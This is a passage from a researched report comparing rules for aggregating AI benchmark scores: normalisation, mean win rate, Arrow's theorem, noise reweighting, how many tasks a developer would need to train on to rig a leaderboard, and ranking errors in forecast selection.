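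| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.116 | 5 | 7 | 164 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.106 | 6 | 6 | 185 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.102 | 7 | 4 | 235 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.031 | 8 | 8 | 38 |

Six of the eight ranks changed, and eight of the 28 pairs of models swapped order. The new order is closer to the number of tasks on which each model beat the expert. Chen and colleagues don't claim that 0.5 is the right minimum, and accept that a benchmark may reasonably penalise severe slowdowns. A company that can't tolerate one very slow program might prefer the official ranking, but a reader who sees only the overall score can't tell how few tasks produced it.

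They also checked whether the experts' changes were reliable references by rerunning them three times on each of four types of cloud computer. In SWE-fficiency, 411 of the 498 tasks met the benchmark's own validity rule every time. In SWE-Perf, a similar benchmark, only 11 of 140 did. The median expert change in SWE-Perf reduced running time by 0.03%, so measurement noise could easily make the reference appear slower than the original program.

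### Weights that depend on the other competitors

NeuCo-Bench tests ways of compressing satellite data. In a 2025 competition, teams had to reduce each set of images to 1,024 numbers without knowing which tasks the organisers would use the numbers for. The nine tasks in the final included estimating the amount of forest and the temperature of cities.

*NeuCo-Bench* (Vinge, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) ranked the teams on each task and averaged the ranks, weighting each task in proportion to the standard deviation of the teams' scores. Tasks on which all teams scored about the same therefore counted for little. As intended, these included the tasks with random or badly corrupted labels, where no team could show real skill.

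But the weights also changed whenever a team submitted a new entry. Late in the competition, an entry from the team that finished third altered them by a few per cent, which swapped the top two teams even though neither had changed its own work. The new leader had a weighted average rank of 2.31 and the other team had 2.44. On the unweighted mean of the task scores, the team now in second place was ahead by 15.2 to 14.9.

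A very weak entry can have a larger effect. Suppose four teams score 78, 80, 80 and 82 on a task, which gives a standard deviation of 1.4. Adding an entry that scores 5 raises the standard deviation to 30. The task's weight before rescaling then grows more than twentyfold, although the four teams are no easier to tell apart. Vinge and colleagues noticed this problem with their own random baseline, which did badly on tasks that several real teams had solved well.

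The swap did little harm in this case because the organisers had planned two winners, one for the weighted ranking and one for the highest mean score. Vinge and colleagues recommend the unweighted mean for long-running leaderboards, where one entry shouldn't change the order of the others.

In Hudson's system for banks, the competing models also affect a model's score, but they do so by changing the scale. The system sets the average model's rating on each kind of work to 50 and the standard deviation to 10. A ten-point gap is therefore always one standard deviation, and Hudson argues that it always means the same thing. But adding many weak models increases the standard deviation, so the same difference between two strong models translates into fewer points.

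### Whether a new rule ranks models more correctly

Documents like these can show that a rule changes a ranking, and they often give good reasons for choosing it, but they can't show that the new ranking is more correct unless they compare it with something outside the scores being combined. Hugging Face argued from two imaginary models and didn't check whether the normalised order better predicted which models people found useful. Chen and colleagues call their recalculated rankings diagnostics rather than replacements.

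Reflection checked another part of its testing against human raters. It used an AI judge to compare models' answers in conversation and put the results on a scale where the rival model GLM-5.2 scored 1,000. Beam scored about 1,044, which implied that it would win 56.5% of comparisons with GLM-5.2. Human raters preferred Beam in 56.3% of comparisons. Reflection reports no similar check on the overall score that combines categories.

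The 2025 paper behind Epoch's index tested whether the index could predict a model's "time horizon", which measures the length of tasks the model can complete by how long they take a human. The researchers fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation, while the median for 18 individual benchmarks was 62%. This is good evidence that combining many benchmarks is better than relying on one. But the researchers didn't report how well a plain average of the same scores did, so the advantage may come from the number of benchmarks rather than the way the index combines them.

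## Testing how easily scoring rules can be swayed

Researchers can also judge a scoring rule by how easily somebody could change its winner, even if they don't know which model is really best. They take a finished score table, alter it in a way that shouldn't matter or that a developer might be able to arrange, and check whether a different model comes first.

### Tasks as voters

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Each task ranks the models, and the scoring rule combines these rankings into one. Some rules use only the rankings, while others, such as the mean, also use the size of the differences between the models' scores.

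The best-known rule of the first kind in machine learning is mean win rate, the share of rivals that a model matches or beats on each task, averaged over the tasks. In the invented four-task benchmark, B beats both rivals on two tasks and one rival on the other two, so its mean win rate is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.75. A gets 0.5 and C gets 0.25. A's 30-point lead over B on the puzzles adds no more to its score than its one-point lead over C on the yes/no questions.

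In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a voting rule that uses only rankings can't meet four reasonable conditions at once if there are at least three candidates. Applied to benchmarks, the conditions are:

1. No single task dictates the overall ranking.
2. If every task ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
3. The overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.
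4. The rule produces a ranking whatever the tasks' rankings are.

Mean win rate fails the third condition. With three copies of E, the weak model that reversed a ranking under worst-to-best scaling, in the comparison, A would lead B by 0.80 to 0.75. This is because A beats each copy on all four tasks, while B does so on only three.

Another rule, pairwise majority, ranks one model above another if it does better on more than half of the tasks. Adding E can't affect the order of A and B under this rule, but the rule may not produce a ranking. In one of Zhang and Hardt's examples, with nine tasks, the first model beats the second on six, the second beats the third on seven, and the third beats the first on five. Whichever model was ranked at the top, another would have beaten it on most tasks.

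Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to rules that use the scores themselves, such as normalising against fixed references, but these rules require someone to decide how many points on one task are worth a point on another. Zhang and Hardt note that critics of score-based voting have long called the equivalent conversion between voters' scores arbitrary.

### Changing the weights by adding noise

Zhang and Hardt also measured how far harmless-looking changes can move a ranking. For benchmarks that average scores, they calculated the effect of replacing some of the correct answers in a task's answer key with random ones. This shouldn't change which models are better at the task, but it shrinks the gaps between them. If 60% of the key stays intact, a ten-point gap shrinks to about six points, so the task has about 60% of its former weight in the average.

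In the invented benchmark, randomising a quarter of the puzzle answers would cut A's lead over B on that task from 30 points to 22.5. B leads by 23 points on the other three tasks combined, so B would come first.

For each real benchmark, a program searched for the amounts of noise that changed the ranking most, randomising up to about 99% of a task. Zhang and Hardt compared the resulting change in ranking with the benchmark's diversity, which is 0 if every task ranks the models identically and 1 if the rankings are unrelated.

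| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Diversity | Pairs that changed order | Largest move by one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 8 | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | 9 places |
| GLUE | 9 | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | 62 places |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, first version | 6 | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | 85 places |

Benchmarks with more diverse tasks had less stable rankings. The correlation between diversity and the share of pairs that changed order was 0.96. But this figure appears to include three benchmarks that Zhang and Hardt made for comparison. One of them repeats a single task 100 times, and another has purely random scores. Those two lie at the extremes by design, so they probably strengthen the correlation.

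Some of this trade-off is unavoidable, since changing the weights can't change the ranking if all the tasks rank the models the same way. A designer could get a perfectly stable ranking by using copies of one task, so stability alone doesn't make a benchmark good. The Open LLM Leaderboard looks especially unstable because Zhang and Hardt used only its top 100 models out of thousands. Many of these presumably had similar scores, and some of the disagreement between tasks could be sampling noise.

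This experiment also gives an indirect idea of how much the choice of reference models could matter, because normalising also reweights tasks. With the references used earlier, normalising the invented benchmark has the same effect on the ranking as keeping all the yes/no answers, half of the quiz and coding answers, and a fifth of the puzzle answers.

Zhang and Hardt required at least 10% of every task to stay intact, which let the weights differ by up to a factor of ten. The same difference would arise if one task's reference gap were ten times another's. Under this limit, the model that moved furthest shifted by 18% to 71% of the length of the list, depending on the benchmark. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, even weights that differed by at most a factor of two could reverse the order of 13% of model pairs and move one model about 45 places.

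Those are the most disruptive weights the program could find, so references chosen for good reasons would usually change a ranking much less. Someone who chose the references after seeing the scores could get closer to these extremes, but only if suitable reference models existed.

For benchmarks that use mean win rate, Zhang and Hardt instead took the top fifth of the models and searched for weaker models whose inclusion would change the order within that top group. On more than half of the 11 benchmarks, at least one top model moved by half the length of the group's ranking or more. But seven of the benchmarks were image tests with only 26 models, so the top group had about five models and moving half the length of its ranking meant moving only two places.

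### How many tasks a developer must train on

Developers can also train a model on a benchmark's own questions. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) compare this to bribing voters to rank a candidate higher, and calculate the smallest number of tasks a developer would have to train a given model on to bring it to first place. Unlike train-before-test, which gives every model the extra training, this gives it to only one.

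For the mean, the answer is simple. Suppose a model's mean is Δ below the leader's on a benchmark of m tasks. Let G₁ be the most that training could add to its score on any one task, G₂ the second most, and so on. The developer needs the smallest k for which

G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₖ ≥ m × Δ

The right-hand side is the total number of points the model must gain, and the quickest way to gain them is to start with the tasks that offer the most.

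In the invented benchmark, C's mean is 5.5 points below A's, so C needs 4 × 5.5 = 22 more points across the four tasks to match it. If training produced a perfect score on one task, C would gain 65 points on the puzzles, 54 on the quiz, 52 on coding or 39 on the yes/no questions, so its developer could close the gap by training it on any one of them.

Under mean win rate, C would need perfect scores on two more tasks to overtake B. A perfect score on one would raise C's win rate to 0.5, but B would still have 0.625. Perfect scores on both the quiz and the yes/no questions would put C ahead of B by 0.75 to 0.5.

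Gordienko and colleagues made this calculation for every model in two sets of published results. The first covers 22 models on the 57 subjects of the knowledge test MMLU, with scores from HELM, Stanford University's collection of language-model tests. The second covers 4,507 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning test. The researchers assumed that a model would get a perfect score on any task it trained on and keep its score on the rest.

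| Scoring rule | MMLU subjects needed by the median model | BIG-Bench Hard tasks needed by the median model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 of 57 (28%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate was the hardest rule to manipulate on both benchmarks. Many of the leaderboard's models are closely related and were uploaded from the same account, but keeping only the best model from each of the 718 accounts changed just one median, which fell from 22 tasks to 21 under mean win rate.

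They also proved that finding the smallest set of tasks under mean win rate is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case quickly. This gives little protection in practice, because ordinary optimisation software, which a developer could also use, found exact answers for both benchmarks.

### Models near the top

A strong model is a more realistic concern than a median one, because its developer would need to raise its scores on only a few tasks to reach first place, whereas a median model would need a suspiciously large improvement.

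On MMLU, three of the 22 models could come first under the mean with training on five subjects or fewer, including the leader, which needed no training. Under mean win rate, no other model could overtake the leader this way. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 44 of the 4,507 models could come first under the mean after training on five tasks or fewer, compared with about 22 under mean win rate and about 15 under pairwise majority. Among these strong models, mean win rate was still harder to sway than the mean, but pairwise majority was the hardest to sway.

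Assuming perfect scores also makes the mean look worse compared with the win rate. A perfect score may be far above the best rival's, and all of the excess counts towards the mean, whereas the win rate is the same whether a model beats its best rival by one point or by 40.

Suppose training added only 15 points to C's score on each chosen task. C would need training on two tasks to gain its 22 points under the mean. It would still need two under mean win rate, because 15 points are enough to take it past B on the quiz and the yes/no questions. The win rate therefore has no advantage in this example.

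Gordienko and colleagues also adjust for each model's room for improvement, and the result supports the same conclusion. For the mean, they divide the number of tasks a model needs by the number it would need if every task offered its average gain. The median result on BIG-Bench Hard is 0.81, so a developer who trains on the most favourable tasks usually needs about a fifth fewer of them. The equivalent figure for mean win rate is 0.92, which makes the two rules much closer on this measure than 13 tasks and 22 tasks suggest.

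Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions favour the developer. Real training on leaked questions may raise scores only partly and may lower them on other tasks. They suggest that future work limit the size of the gains, which would be a fairer test of the mean.

### Why Stanford stopped using win rates

Stanford originally ranked models in HELM by mean win rate. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) explain that the tests used different measures, including exact matches for some answers and a word-overlap score for translations. They thought that averaging these scores would produce a number with no clear meaning, while a win rate makes sense whatever the units. They admitted that a win rate can't be interpreted on its own, because it depends on which other models are compared.

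In March 2025, a newer version called HELM Capabilities switched to the mean. Stanford CRFM (2025), the research centre that runs HELM, said it switched because win rates depend on which models are compared and small changes in scores can reverse ranks.

The invented benchmark illustrates the second reason. A scored 62 on the yes/no questions and C scored 61. If C had scored 63, its mean win rate would have risen from 0.25 to 0.375 and A's would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.375, leaving the two tied. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a two-point change could easily be due to chance. The same change would raise C's plain mean by only half a point, leaving it five points behind A's.

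HELM Capabilities has five tests, which made the switch easier. Four already had scores between 0 and 1. The fifth, WildBench, rates conversations from 1 to 10, so Stanford normalises its scores against the ends of that scale by subtracting 1 and dividing by 9.

The first results show how one high score can put a model first when models are ranked by their mean. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 0.679, just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674, and Stanford CRFM attributes Gemini's position mainly to its high score on the mathematics test. Other models led on each of the remaining four tests, including Claude on two. Similarly, A wins the invented benchmark because of the puzzles.

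Gordienko and colleagues mention the switch and present their results as an argument against it. HELM has been in maintenance mode since 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, so Stanford probably won't reconsider.

### Ranks that favour the wrong forecast

A rule that ignores the size of differences can also choose the wrong model when nobody is cheating. Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with forecasts in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*.

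A shop might want to forecast how much stock would meet demand on 99% of days. Forecasting too high leaves it with a little unsold stock, but forecasting too low loses customers. The usual scoring formula for such a forecast penalises each unit of underestimation 99 times as heavily as a unit of overestimation. Lower scores are better, and the correct forecast has the lowest average score in the long run.

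Corani and colleagues simulated 100,000 series of random values and compared the correct forecast with one that was too low because it assumed too little variation.

| Values per series | Mean score, correct forecast | Mean score, wrong forecast | Series on which the wrong forecast did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 91% |
| 28 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 58% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 37% |

Any single value has about a 2.4% chance of exceeding the wrong forecast, so a series of four values has a roughly 91% chance (0.976⁴) of containing none that do. On those series the wrong forecast does slightly better because it is lower. On the rest it usually does much worse. The mean score includes those large losses, while the mean rank and the win rate depend only on how often each forecast does better. Only longer series correct the error. Adding more series of the same length doesn't help, because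 the wrong forecast would still win about 91% of them.

The same thing seems to happen with real data. Corani and colleagues compared two standard statistical models of demand, the Poisson and the negative binomial, on 30,490 daily sales series from a forecasting competition and on two smaller datasets. The negative binomial allows for larger spikes in demand. For the stock needed to meet demand 99.5% of the time, the negative binomial had the better mean score on all three datasets. But on the competition data, the Poisson had the better mean rank at every test length up to the maximum of 28 days.

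Nobody knows the true model of real sales, so Corani and colleagues had to assume that the negative binomial was the right choice. Earlier research supports this assumption, and so does the trend in their own results. For a slightly less extreme forecast, at 97.5%, the Poisson had the better mean rank at first, but the negative binomial overtook it as the test got longer.

Sales series differ in size, so Corani and colleagues had to scale each one before averaging. They tried three divisors: the average day-to-day change in sales, the average level of sales, and the score of a simple reference model on the earlier data. The same model had the best mean with all three. They conclude that the choice of divisor matters less than forecasters had assumed, but still recommend checking at least two.

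This argument is strongest where rare failures far outweigh all other results. The percentage of correct answers on a test with hundreds of questions is less skewed, so ranks are less likely to favour the wrong language model for this reason. They could still wrongly favour an agent that usually makes programs slightly faster but occasionally makes a program hundreds of times slower.

Corani and colleagues prefer means and Gordienko and colleagues argue for win rates, but their results don't conflict. Win rates ignore the size of a lead, which limits what a developer can gain from one suspiciously high score but also hides a real and serious failure. An organiser who mainly fears cheating has some reason to use win rates, while someone choosing a model from trustworthy results has better reason to use a mean.

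### Evidence on fixed reference models

None of these experiments directly tests how easily somebody could sway a score normalised against fixed lower and upper reference models. Zhang and Hardt tested raw means and win rates, and Gordienko and colleagues tested raw means, medians and two rules based on rankings. Corani and colleagues included a reference model among their divisors, but they compared only two forecasting models and didn't subtract a lower reference.

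Scoring models against a reference can favour a wrong forecast. Some forecasting benchmarks, such as fev-bench, divide a model's scores by a reference model's scores and take the geometric mean of the ratios. In the simulation with four values per series, this made the wrong forecast look 6.6% better than the correct one. With 28 values, it looked 2.4% worse, as it should. Corani and colleagues prefer to divide by a score from the earlier data and take an ordinary average, which avoided this problem. Normalised benchmark scores usually take an ordinary average too, but their references are measured on the same questions as the models, as in the first method.

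The formula from Gordienko and colleagues also works for normalised means if you divide each possible gain by the gap between the task's two references. With the references used earlier, C's normalised scores add up to 2.3 and B's to 3.3, so C needs to gain 1.0 to match B. A perfect score on the yes/no questions would add 3.9, because the references there are only ten points apart. A perfect score on the puzzles would add 1.3, which is also enough. C's developer would need to improve on only one task, as with raw scores.

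Clipping normalised scores at 1 makes this harder. C starts 1.4 behind B and can gain at most 0.9 on any one task, so its developer would need two tasks to close the gap. Mean win rate gives the same protection in this example. Adding weak models can't undermine the protection from clipping, but clipping still hides progress beyond the upper reference.

*OpenMHC* (2026), a benchmark for models that analyse wearable-sensor data, comes closer to a direct check. It scores each model by its improvement over a reference model, and its researchers recalculated the overall scores with three references for each type of problem. For forecasting, these were Seasonal Naive and two automatic statistical methods. They also compared the scores with average ranks and tried another accuracy measure for the yes/no predictions. The new measure changed some overall scores by up to 8.45 points, but the best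 model and the top three stayed the same.

Checks like these can show whether a ranking changes when one reasonable reference is replaced with another. They don't measure how much a developer could gain by choosing the reference or training on particular tasks. Liu and colleagues' test of a second reference on Accelerate Bench has the same limitation, because nobody searched for the reference that would distort the ranking most.

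The choice between ranks and scores may also make little difference on many benchmarks. *ScoringBench* (2026) tests models that make predictions from tables of data. It ranked them by average rank and by average standardised score, which measures how far a model's score is from the average of all the models on each dataset. The two methods had an average correlation of about 0.97, so they largely agreed on the overall ranking, but they could still disagree about which model came first.

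Lin and Lin also compared scoring rules on the same data using their prediction test, which checks rankings against benchmarks they had set aside. The table gives the average Spearman correlations for two groups of models, split by how many scores each model had on ten well-known benchmarks.

| Rule | Models with at least three scores | Models with at least one score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of standardised scores | 0.827 | 0.765 |
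| Ability and difficulty estimated together, with curves | 0.840 | 0.799 |
| Ability and difficulty estimated together, with straight lines | 0.849 | 0.815 |

The second rule resembles the one behind Epoch AI's index. It did slightly better than a simple average, and its advantage was larger in the group that included models with few scores, since an average is most misleading for those models. The straight-line version did at least as well as the curves, so the exact formula seems to matter less than whether the rule adjusts for difficulty.
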